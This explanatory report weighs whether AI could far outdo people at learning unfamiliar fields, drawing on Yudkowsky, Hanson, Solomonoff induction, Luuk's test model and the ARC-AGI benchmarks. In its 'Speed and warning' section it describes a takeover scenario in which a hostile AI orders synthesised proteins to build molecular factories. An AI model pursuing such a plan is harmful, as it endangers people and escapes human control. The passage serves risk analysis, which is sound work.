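# Whether AI Could Far Outdo People at Learning New Fields and Reusing Known Methods

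## The claim, the objection and the terms

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe assume that a system better than people at learning in general would master unfamiliar fields quickly and be far better at putting existing techniques to new uses. The main objection is that practical progress comes from trial and error, and from data and skills that people build up over years, and that intelligence cannot replace these.

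Suppose an AI system writes software and proves theorems as well as any person, and someone asks it to design and make turbine blades for a jet engine, which its developers never trained it to do. Textbooks, patents and journal papers describe the alloys and the casting process, and the system can read them far faster than an engineer could. It can borrow numerical methods from other branches of engineering to model the flow of air round the blade. It must then cast the blades. Foundry engineers learn what makes a batch go wrong by working with a particular furnace, and they have never written down much of what they know. To learn how long a blade will last, somebody must hold a hot specimen under load until it stretches or breaks, which can take thousands of hours. The dispute is about how much a better learner could shorten this whole process.

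### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that a better general learner gains a large lead over people in almost any field, including foundry work. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* sets out the reasoning on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A machine can learn general patterns of thought from human examples and then run them faster and with fewer mistakes. Similarly, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue considered how a game might continue, as its programmers did when they played, but more quickly and accurately. A machine can also use a teacher's techniques for a purpose the teacher never had in mind, as a good student does.

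The website adds a thought experiment about Tycho Brahe, the astronomer whose records of planetary positions later led Johannes Kepler to conclude that planets move in ellipses. Imagine an AI that has seen only texts from before 1602 and must predict each position of Mars that Brahe will write in his journal. Training strengthens the parts of the system that predict well, so it would favour parts that can work out how planets move, which Brahe himself never did. This is a good argument that records can hold more than their makers understood. It supports the strong claim less well, because Brahe has already made the observations. The website concedes, in an answer drafted in early 2025, that language models were not quite exceeding their teachers yet, and a later note adds that AI systems had since begun to do new mathematics.

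The weak form of the claim limits the large lead to fields where records are rich and tests are easy to run. A test here means one trial whose outcome comes from the world or from a reliable checker, never from the learner's own reasoning. The easiest tests use an automatic checker, a program that reliably tells whether an attempt succeeded, such as a proof checker in mathematics or a test suite in software. *Position* (2026), which argues that general AI will need an explicit memory like the one people have, gives two conditions for AI's advantage from sheer volume of experience: the possible actions must be finite and well defined, and checking a result must be easy and unambiguous. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, while the turbine blade meets neither.

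The objection to the claim also comes in a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form is that reasoning cannot replace tests at all, so a better learner gains no large lead in any practical field. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with Archimedes, who was brilliant but did not come up with the normal distribution, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or the theory of relativity. The paper explains this with a ladder of accumulated knowledge that has prehistoric knowledge at step 0 and relativity at step 1000. It places Archimedes at roughly 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. On this view, no amount of thinking would have carried Archimedes over the missing steps. A superintelligent AI would presumably produce hypotheses faster, but the physical world would still limit how fast experiments could test them.

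The step numbers are only illustrative, and the argument treats two kinds of obstacle as one. Relativity depended on observations that nobody in antiquity had made. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed only mathematics, which took people centuries to build, and the example of Archimedes doesn't rule out a much better reasoner building it sooner. Archimedes also lacked the written knowledge that a present-day system has. The argument therefore applies most strongly to facts that nobody has recorded yet, and very little to well-documented fields.

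The weak objection is that, although intelligence helps, slow tests and unwritten skill keep AI's lead small or delay it in many practical fields. *Position* supplies half of the case with its two conditions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) supplies the other half, as it predicts that gaps in unwritten skill will hold AI back on frontier tasks. It also proposes remedies, such as recording how people work and letting machines learn by a kind of apprenticeship, so the obstacle need not be permanent.

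The weak claim and the weak objection are compatible, because they apply to fields on opposite sides of the same boundary. Someone who accepts both still has to find out which fields fall on each side, and whether AI can move the boundary by filling in missing records or making tests cheaper.

### Three activities

Much of the disagreement comes from using "learning" for three different activities: absorbing what others have recorded, adapting a known method, and finding out what nobody has recorded. The turbine blade example requires all three.

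Domain learning means becoming competent in an unfamiliar field, whether from its records, from instruction or from practice. A system that reads quickly and forgets little has an obvious advantage in learning from records, but whether it becomes competent depends on how much of their knowledge the field's practitioners have written down.

Method reuse means applying or adapting an existing technique to a problem it was not made for. The difficulty lies in recognizing that the technique could work and adapting it until it does. Broad knowledge should help, because a method from one specialism may be unknown in another. But the adapted method still needs to be tested, since a wrong fit can look convincing on paper.

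Some of what nobody has recorded is unknown to everyone, such as how long a blade will last in an alloy that no one has cast before. The rest is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that practitioners have but have not written down, and that they usually pass on by working together. *The Vibe-Automation of Automation* (2026), following the philosophers Michael Polanyi and Gilbert Ryle, defines tacit knowledge more strictly, as knowledge that resists complete statement in rules. The distinction matters because cameras and interviews might capture what foundry engineers have merely never bothered to write down, but if the engineers could not write it down however hard they tried, a learner needs demonstrations or practice of its own.

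Philosophers have argued about machines and tacit knowledge for half a century, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts. Hubert Dreyfus held in 1972 that rule-based AI would fail because skilled performance depends on embodied know-how. Harry Collins held in 1990 that expert systems, the rule-based advisers of that period, could not contain knowledge embedded in social practice, and in 2018 he extended the doubt to deep learning. Budding argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's technical sense, although Davies himself denied that neural networks could. The foundry only needs to know whether the machine can do what the engineer does. *The Vibe-Automation of Automation* takes roughly this view, arguing that generative systems do not possess tacit knowledge as people do but give users access to practices that once required a skilled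 person.

The closed-loop experiment is the nearest thing to a mechanical method for discovering facts that are new to everyone. An AI system chooses experiments, machines or technicians run them, and the system uses the results to choose the next ones. A good learner can pick more informative trials and remove the idle time between them, though there is a mathematical limit to how much anyone can infer from a few results. A trial that lasts thousands of hours will still take that long unless somebody finds a shorter one that predicts the same outcome.

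### What "much better" could mean

One learner can far outdo another by needing less data, taking less calendar time, costing less, or covering more fields. Sample efficiency refers to the first of these, and describes how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

A system can easily do better than a person on one of these measures and worse on another. Suppose that an engineer arrives at a good design after 100 attempts over a year, while a thousand copies of an AI system each make one attempt in a simulator in one afternoon and pool what they find. If the system matches the engineer this way, it has used ten times the data in a tiny fraction of the time. Its cost depends on the price of an attempt, so a thousand failures may cost very little in a simulator but much more in a foundry, where each one spoils a casting. A lead in this one field also doesn't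 show how many others the system could enter, which matters for the strong claim but not for the weak one.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes the speed of acquiring new skills, rather than performance on tasks already learned, as the goal by which to judge AI. This is closer to this report's question than an ordinary exam score is. But a system that learns quickly may still need a lot of data, and measuring speed alone reveals that need only where data are slow or expensive to collect.

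Data also enters the comparison twice, once when developers train a system and again when the system meets a new task. Anyone who counts only the second will credit a model with quick learning when its training may have covered something very similar. Anyone who adds in all of the training data will find the model absurdly slow beside a person, and will overlook that developers pay for training once and that every copy then benefits. If D is the amount of training data, d the further data that each new task requires, and n the number of tasks, the average per task is

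D/n + d.

As n grows, each task's share of the training shrinks towards zero and the average approaches d, but only for tasks the training helps with. For a field it left out, developers may have to enlarge D first. *Position* treats this dependence on a continuing supply of new data as a weakness of present systems and contrasts it with one-shot learning, the human ability to learn from a single instance. Judging learning ability requires both quantities. Predicting how long an already trained system would take in an unfamiliar field requires d, the time it takes to collect it, and the time any further training would take.

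A system can use the new data in a temporary or a lasting way. With in-context learning, a model uses new material placed in its input, such as the foundry's manual, without changing its parameters, the numbers set during training. With continual learning, a model makes lasting improvements from experience gained after deployment. An engineer who spoils a batch in March casts differently in April, but a system that has only in-context learning needs the March notes in its input again.

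### Architecture, content and competence

The dispute took much of its present shape in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. The debate covered more than learning a new field, but it depended on what makes a mind good at anything. Hanson named two possible answers, architecture and content. A system's architecture is its most important and least modular features, and its content is its many small, modular ones.

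Yudkowsky stressed architecture, arguing that the invention of science added to human knowledge but left the brain's algorithms unchanged, so history contains no example of people redesigning the thing that does the learning. To show how much those algorithms matter, he pointed to the chimpanzee. Its brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human brain and much the same parts, yet four chimpanzees together cannot match one person, and no amount of teaching will get a chimpanzee to understand that Paris is the capital of France. He inferred that a fairly small change in design had made it possible to learn fields that were out of reach before.

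Hanson thought the same comparison pointed to the importance of content, because humans differ in being able to save and accumulate knowledge that would otherwise die with its owner. He defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He also defended the lesson Lenat had drawn from Eurisko, an earlier self-modifying program, that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. Hanson added that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Twenty deep architectural insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold (2 to the power of 20), but he thought even that was nowhere near enough for one system to overtake the world.

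Yudkowsky called most of Cyc's knowledge fake and suggested replacing its English words with random strings to see what the program could still do. Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. They were closer to agreement about babies. Hanson pointed out that a baby starts with a lot of inherited information about which patterns to attend to, and that adults then direct its attention and tell it things. Yudkowsky pictured an AI similarly, but with less built in at the start. In the terms used above, natural selection has already covered part of the human D, so a plain count of examples is misleading for people too.

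Modern language models don't fit either position neatly. Nobody entered their facts one by one, and Hanson had dismissed as fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Yet these models become useful only after training on an enormous amount of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) addresses a different confusion, between competence and the capacity to learn. The standard definitions of superintelligence descend from the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Drexler objected that this describes competence, whereas people often mean learning capacity when they talk about intelligence. We call a child intelligent for learning well, and an expert intelligent for what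 the expert can already do. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. The two abilities are deeply intertwined in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that performs without learning. They can also pool the experience of many copies and pass on the result as a download, whereas people have to teach and study.

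Superhuman performance in twenty fields is therefore weak evidence about how long a system would take to learn a twenty-first. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) also separates learning from competence, and concludes that many modern AI systems have high competence and low intelligence, though this conclusion depends on definitions the paper offers as conventions. A system could also have the opposite combination. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has imagined a superhuman learner that starts without the skills of any profession. In-context learning makes Drexler's separation less sharp than it was in 2019, because a fixed model can still learn something new from its input.

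### Speed and warning

The answer matters for AI risk because it affects how quickly a hostile or misused system could become dangerous in a field where it began with little skill, and how much warning people would have. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares a gradual scenario, in which AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work and people have some chance to react, with an abrupt one. In the abrupt scenario, an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. To do this, the AI would have to master a technology nobody has, after very few tests. Hanson had already remarked in the 2008 debate that taking over the world might need more than a few mail-order proteins.

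The weak form of the claim is enough for concern about some dangers. Where others have already recorded a harmful technique, a system or its user may only need to absorb and adapt it. Yudkowsky observed that catching up is easier than leading. He attributed China's faster growth, about 8% a year against Australia's 3%, to knowledge that others had produced and China could import cheaply. Where tests are unavoidable, they take time and give other people a chance to notice, because somebody has to order the alloy, hire the furnace and dispose of the failed castings.

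## What theory says a better learner can gain from the same evidence

Two people can learn very different amounts from the same observations. Mathematicians can say how large this difference could get, because they can describe a learner that predicts at least as well, on average, as any other.

### The ideal learner

Solomonoff induction is a procedure for predicting the next item in a stream of data, such as a string of ones and zeros. The learner begins with every computer program that could be generating the stream. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. When a new item arrives, the learner multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave the item. It then predicts the next item by taking the weighted average of all the programs'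 predictions.

However long the stream runs, this learner makes only a limited amount of error. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process, then

total expected squared prediction error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 K.

The error on each item is the difference between the learner's probability that the next bit is a one and the true probability. The learner initially gives the true program a weight of 2^−K, so the probability it assigns to the whole stream is always at least 2^−K times the true probability. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of the true process by at most K ln 2. The expected squared error on each item is at most half the expected excess log loss on that item, so the expected squared errors add up to at most half of K ln 2.

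Suppose the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe. The learner's squared errors then add up to at most about 347, even over an endless stream. If the process involves no chance, the learner's best guess will be wrong at most 1,000 times. Each wrong guess eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight, so after 1,000 wrong guesses only the true program could be left.

So very fast learning is possible in principle, because the number of mistakes depends on how complicated the true process is, and some very general laws of nature take few symbols to write down.

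But no computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, because no general method can tell whether a given program will ever produce an output. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describe it as the most data-efficient learner on average over all computable environments. They add that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains in intelligence. They also think that training a large model to predict internet text can count as a rough approximation, though nobody knows how close it comes. The bound on mistakes assumes unlimited computing, so we can infer little from it about what a machine with a finite computing budget could learn.

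The shortest program must also account for everything in the data. Temperature readings from a foundry depend on both the laws of heat and the worn lining of one particular furnace, and the lining may take far more bits to describe than the laws. A program that is short in one programming language can also be long in another, and this difference matters most when data are few. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat the difference as a fixed overhead and ignore it, but that it may matter in practice.

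### General relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story "That Alien Message" describes a civilization of very bright people who spend decades working out the physics of another universe from a handful of images. In it, he claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not rank the theory above Newton's. He added that it might even guess the theory from a single frame, if the frame showed how a blade of grass bends.

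He argued that people who hear of a limit on learning tend to assume it lies near what they are used to. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. A program stating the equations of general relativity might need only a few thousand bits, while one colour webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds over 7 million. On this count, three frames hold far more data than anyone would need to pick out the theory.

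The physicist and blogger titotal wrote a long reply, which starts by questioning the count because most of those bits repeat one another. A picture from a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on contains hardly any more information than one from a toy camera. An AI would learn a great deal from the first few frames of the apple, perhaps that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that things accelerate as they fall, but the twenty-first frame would add very little to the first twenty.

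The frames also fit too many explanations. titotal points out that two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against masses attracting each other. The pull between them is about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times as hard. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose there is an unseen object 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a massive ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

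Relativity would be much harder to find than Newton's law, because the two theories disagree only slightly in ordinary conditions. Astronomers told them apart by the orbit of Mercury and by starlight that bends about a thousandth of a degree as it passes the Sun. The two pictures titotal offered readers were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory.

Some of this is less damaging than it looks, because Einstein himself started from the observation that someone in a closed, accelerating spaceship could not tell the acceleration from gravity. An AI that considered the spaceship explanation would have one of the main ideas behind general relativity, although it would have no reason yet to build the rest of the theory.

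How far Yudkowsky's claim holds depends on what counts as considering a hypothesis. Solomonoff's learner gives every computable theory some weight before it sees any frames, so in the weakest sense it considers general relativity from the start. titotal argues that what matters is whether the AI could use the knowledge to achieve anything. To be useful in that way, the theory would need enough weight to affect the AI's decisions, and the bound does not imply that it would have that much. The learner only has to predict the next frame, and the rule "red things speed up steadily towards the bottom of the picture" does this as well as Einstein's equations, in fewer bits. In this stronger sense, the claim is unsupported even for the ideal learner, and it is much less likely to hold for any machine that people could build.

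Evidence from actual programs does not support Yudkowsky's claim either. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, led to a discussion of a program that looked for conservation laws in data. Yudkowsky called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed with a critic that it did not support his claim.

The reply shows that some data cannot separate some theories, however clever the reader, but it doesn't show that people learn nearly as much as their data allow. titotal accepts that an AI with everything people have recorded could work out the laws of physics far faster than people did. A real system would have centuries of astronomy to read. The webcam is an extreme case of poor records, so it is a bad guide to fields with good records.

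### Counting tests

A learner that cannot settle a question from existing data can run tests, and how many it needs depends heavily on the kind of test available. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 candidate recipes for an alloy works. Someone who tries them one at a time, with no idea which is likelier to work, will need about 512 tests on average.

If each test could show which half of a list of 1,024 recipes contains the right one, ten tests would be enough, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, it carries only about 0.53 bits of information instead of 1. Finding the right recipe takes 10 bits, so the theoretical requirement is 10/0.53, or about 19 tests. In practice, being nearly certain would take a few more.

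Tests that halve the list may not exist. The 1,024 recipes could come from ten choices with two options each. If each choice separately makes the alloy a little stronger or weaker, the metallurgist can settle them one by one with ten tests. But if the alloy fails unless all ten choices are right, each failure rules out just one recipe. Even a perfect reasoner with no other information would need about 512 tests on average.

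The reasoner can still do better if it has other information. If old papers let it narrow the list to 16 recipes, trying them one at a time takes 8.5 tests on average. Better measurement can also help, because a test with 32 distinguishable results gives more information than a yes-or-no test. Two such tests have 1,024 possible combined results (32 × 32), which could in theory be enough to identify the recipe.

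Fewer tests don't always take less calendar time. A rich foundry could cast all 1,024 recipes at once and get its answer in one round. Ten halving tests can also run at the same time, unless the design of each test depends on the result of the last. In that case they must run in sequence, and extra furnaces won't speed them up.

The value of a faster mind depends on how much of a project is spent waiting for such tests. Suppose a project needs 40 weeks of thinking and 60 weeks of testing, with no overlap. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster cuts the thinking to about seven hours, but the project still takes just over 60 weeks, so it finishes only about 1.7 times faster. No further increase in thinking speed can raise that figure above about 1.7.

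If the same mind also needs only a fifth of the tests, the testing takes 12 weeks and the speed-up becomes about 8.3. With fewer tests but human thinking speed, the project would take 52 weeks, a speed-up of only 1.9, so the large gain requires both faster thinking and fewer tests. The dispute is therefore about how many tests a better reasoner can do without.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that slow tests limit the gain from faster thinking. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such tests to the time spent choosing groceries on a shopping trip. If someone spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour choosing groceries, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, a speed-up of only 2.5 times. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critics about whether the tests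 have to stay that slow.

### A model of choosing what to test

Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, treats that hour as fixed. His paper *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, which uses the example of Archimedes, also contains a mathematical model of how much intelligence can speed up research.

In the model, a researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, and a fraction r of them are productive, meaning that a test of one would lead to an improvement. The researcher's intelligence is a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b, the researcher picks the best hypothesis in the pool and is certain to succeed. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability r. The overall chance of picking a productive hypothesis is

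b + (1 − b)r.

Every test takes the same time, so one researcher's speed-up over another is the ratio of their chances. Luuk sets b at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for a regular researcher.

| Productive fraction r | Chance when b = 0.9 | Chance when b = 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | about 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | about 4.8 |
| near 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 9 |

When half of the hypotheses are productive, guessing works nearly as well as judgement. As productive hypotheses become rarer, guessing succeeds less often and judgement matters more, but the speed-up from judgement never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or 9.

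Luuk then simulated the search. Each run contained 100 real hypotheses, and some could be tested only after others had succeeded. The value of each also depended on which others the researcher had already adopted. In the digital and physical cases, the researcher began with a tenth of the knowledge, and there were nine useless hypotheses for every real one. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital case and 100 in the physical case, where the hypotheses also interacted more. Luuk ran each case 100 times and averaged the results.

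In the digital case, the regular researcher took 90.3 units to make every available improvement and the superintelligence took 10.5, making it 8.6 times as fast. In the physical case, the times were 8,753 and 979, making it 8.9 times as fast. If a unit is an hour, superintelligence shortens the digital project from nearly four days to less than half a day, and the physical one from a year to about 41 days. The regular researcher with digital tests finishes long before the superintelligence with physical ones. This follows largely from the assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, but in some fields the true ratio could be higher.

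Luuk also describes a dilemma for people who expect AI to take off very quickly. When he started the researchers with 70% of the knowledge and added no useless hypotheses, the superintelligence was only 1.8 times as fast as the regular researcher. Adding three useless hypotheses for every real one raised this to 7.5 times, but almost entirely because the regular researcher became slower. The superintelligence took about 12 units without the useless hypotheses and 13 with them. A large lead therefore appears only where the search is hard for everyone else. A big multiplier does not necessarily mean a short timetable, though a 7.5-fold lead could matter a great deal to whoever is behind.

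In the digital case, the speed-up fell from 8.6 to 2.8 when ten of the hypotheses also needed a mandatory approval that took 20 times as long as an ordinary test. The extra wait makes less difference to regular researchers because they already waste so much time.

The ceiling of 9 depends entirely on the value of b assumed for human researchers, which nobody has measured. If b were 0.01, the ceiling would be 90, and if it were 0.45, the ceiling would be 2. Luuk also ran the simulations with weaker baselines. With b at 0.009, the superintelligence was about 55 times faster in both the digital and the physical case. With b at 0.0009, it was 77 and 82 times faster, respectively. The model shows that the advantage is limited for any given b, but not whether that limit is small.

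The model also keeps b the same however hard the problem is. A researcher with a b of 0.1 finds the best hypothesis one time in ten, whether the pool holds 20 candidates or 20 million. Real people probably get worse as the pool grows, and a better reasoner might get worse more slowly, in which case the ratio between them would rise with difficulty. Luuk presents the ceiling as independent of task difficulty, but this is true in the model only because he assumes b is constant.

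The assumption that each test has a fixed cost matters just as much. Luuk calls it the strongest assumption in the model and admits that a superintelligence might invent experiments that test several hypotheses together, or find cheaper substitutes. He replies that a new method also needs testing before people can rely on it. This is true, but they can test it once and then use it many times, and he acknowledges that the simulation leaves out the later savings.

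Luuk's treatment of what a test can reveal is less convincing. Each simulated test gives only a yes or no about one hypothesis. He argues that richer results would reduce the number of tests by a constant factor, which the ceiling already covers. But in the alloy example, the factor grows with the number of recipes. With 1,024 recipes, using tests that each rule out half the remaining recipes cuts the average number of tests from 512 to 10, a factor of about 51. With about a million recipes, the average falls from roughly 524,000 to 20, a factor of about 26,000. Richer tests add little in Luuk's model because it assumes that even the best researcher knows which hypothesis is right before testing it, an assumption he himself calls unrealistically generous.

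The model also omits the reuse of earlier results, so it addresses only part of the claim about better learners. Despite these criticisms, it still implies a minimum time. If a problem needs a certain number of tests, one after another, no amount of intelligence can solve it in less than that number times the length of a test. A better reasoner can finish sooner only by needing fewer tests or making them shorter.

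### Fewer tests, or better ones

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a good reasoner can reduce both. They say it can often find the answer in existing records, as in the example of Brahe's journal. When a test is unavoidable, it may find a quicker one that is about as reliable, or combine many complicated tests and do the hard work of separating the results afterwards. It may also build equipment that runs experiments much faster, which is one aim of closed-loop laboratories.

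They also suggest running many quick, unreliable tests instead of a few good ones, and information theory supports this. Suppose a reliable test that halves the list of recipes takes 100 days, while a quick version takes one day but gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. Ten reliable tests run in sequence would take 1,000 days, but about 84 quick ones could in theory provide as much information in 84 days. This works only if the errors are independent. A hotter specimen of turbine alloy breaks sooner, but if it breaks for a different reason from a blade in service, repeating the test 84 times will increase confidence in the same misleading answer.

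Their best evidence that thought can replace tests is that people with the same brains need far fewer full trials when each one is very expensive. Software engineers can change a program cheaply, so they try things constantly and fix whatever breaks. Engineers who build space probes can't do this, so they spend a long time getting the design right, pack in as many experiments as they can, and include general equipment that scientists can direct from Earth when they think of something new.

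The comparison shows that the number of tests a problem requires isn't fixed. But probe designers depend on physics that earlier generations tested thoroughly, and before launch they shake, heat and freeze the parts on the ground, where testing is cheaper. A reasoner in a field without such theory, or without a good substitute for the final trial, would have less to reason from.

If Anyone Builds It also points to the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. People expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. This counts against Luuk's fixed test cost, since each measurement became much cheaper during the project. It is weaker evidence that calendar time can fall dramatically, because the project still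 took 13 years, much of it spent developing the better methods.

Eight years passed before astronomers confirmed Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, by photographing stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, this delay held up no real progress, because general relativity already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Scientists usually give a theory less credit for explaining old data than for predicting new data, partly to guard against people who adjust a theory until it fits. A reasoner that could trust its own honesty would not need this precaution and could have accepted general relativity sooner.

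The argument is reasonable for relativity, which had little room for adjustment, but it would be risky as a general policy because many elegant theories have fitted the known facts and then failed. Einstein, like the imagined reader of Brahe's journal, relied on other people's observations, so his case supports the weak form of the claim better than the strong one.

A reasoner can sometimes skip a test by preparing for every likely answer. According to the website, the builders of the GPS satellites provided for keeping time both with and without Einstein's theory. This works when there are two possibilities and an extra clock is cheap, but not when there are too many possibilities to prepare for, such as 1,024 candidate alloys for a turbine blade.

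### The limits of prediction

Thought can replace a test only if the reasoner can predict the test's result. Kaj Sotala examined how far such prediction could go in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He treats intelligence as the ability to learn from little data which actions will achieve a goal, a definition close to sample efficiency.

The case for a low limit comes partly from the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, quoted in the 2016 draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He argues that uncertainty grows as a forecaster looks further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps. Weather forecasters face this problem because they can measure only a small part of the atmosphere, and small initial errors grow into large ones. If errors doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise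 would extend useful forecasts by only about 20 days.

Sotala accepts that such limits exist but denies that people must be near them. As evidence, the 2016 draft cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its best participants, known as superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the questions, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. But they predicted events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, the superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07. They were also more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days ahead.

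These results show that it is possible to forecast much better than ordinary forecasters do, and that general skill at weighing evidence can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. They provide less evidence about how much better than the superforecasters a forecaster could be. The paper's conclusions also became more cautious. In the draft, Sotala wrote that the limits hardly restrict AI in practice, and that AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks. In the revised version, Sotala concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and that a rapid rise in its real-world abilities cannot be ruled out.

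His account also helps to sort fields by whether people can become expert in them. People develop expertise where the same kinds of situation recur and they quickly learn whether they were right. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and people who choose students for admission perform badly. Weather forecasters perform well even though the weather is chaotic, because they can check a forecast against the next day's weather.

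In some of the other fields, a better learner might notice patterns that people miss, but it would get just as little feedback. Admissions officers never find out how most of the applicants they rejected would have done at their university. A machine that read every application perfectly would not learn this either, unless the university admitted some applicants it would otherwise have rejected.

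## Tests that give people and AI the same unfamiliar task

A more direct way to compare learners is to give people and AI systems the same unfamiliar task and measure what each needs to master it. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

Most benchmarks measure what a system can already do. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is a poor guide to intelligence, because enough built-in knowledge or practice can produce high skill at almost any task. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalize from that experience to the tasks. Suppose two students who know no chemistry each score 80% on the same chemistry exam, one after studying for a week and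 the other after a year. By Chollet's definition, the student who studied for a week is more intelligent.

Chen (2026) compares six definitions of intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence* and prefers one based on prediction, which is what Solomonoff's ideal learner does best. But Chollet's definition is more useful for judging how quickly a newcomer could master a field.

A fair comparison between people and AI needs material that was absent from the AI's training. In Chollet's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, keeps the scored puzzles secret, but it still found signs that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had been trained on ARC data. The model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the numbers used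 for those colours in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of these, the model may find a secret puzzle much less unfamiliar.

### Games without instructions

The Foundation's next benchmark replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of them, 110 of which are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game starts with an easy level that introduces it, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions like green for "go", so a player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and some things move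 with a purpose.

The scoring counts the actions a player takes on first meeting a game, including those spent finding out how it works. Each action is a test in the sense used earlier, since the game determines its outcome. Thinking is free. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a, the system's score for that level is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

A system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing. To save money, the Foundation stops a system once it has taken five times the human median number of actions for a level.

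When the benchmark was released in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%. The Foundation made its human baseline less demanding in April, and the best score became 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Squaring makes slow play look worse than it is, but a system that finished every level within the action limit would still score about 4% or more, so the models must have left most levels unfinished.

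### How well people do

The Foundation's claim that people can solve all of the games means only that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. The Foundation tested more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco and dropped the games that didn't meet this standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the others. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Overall, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

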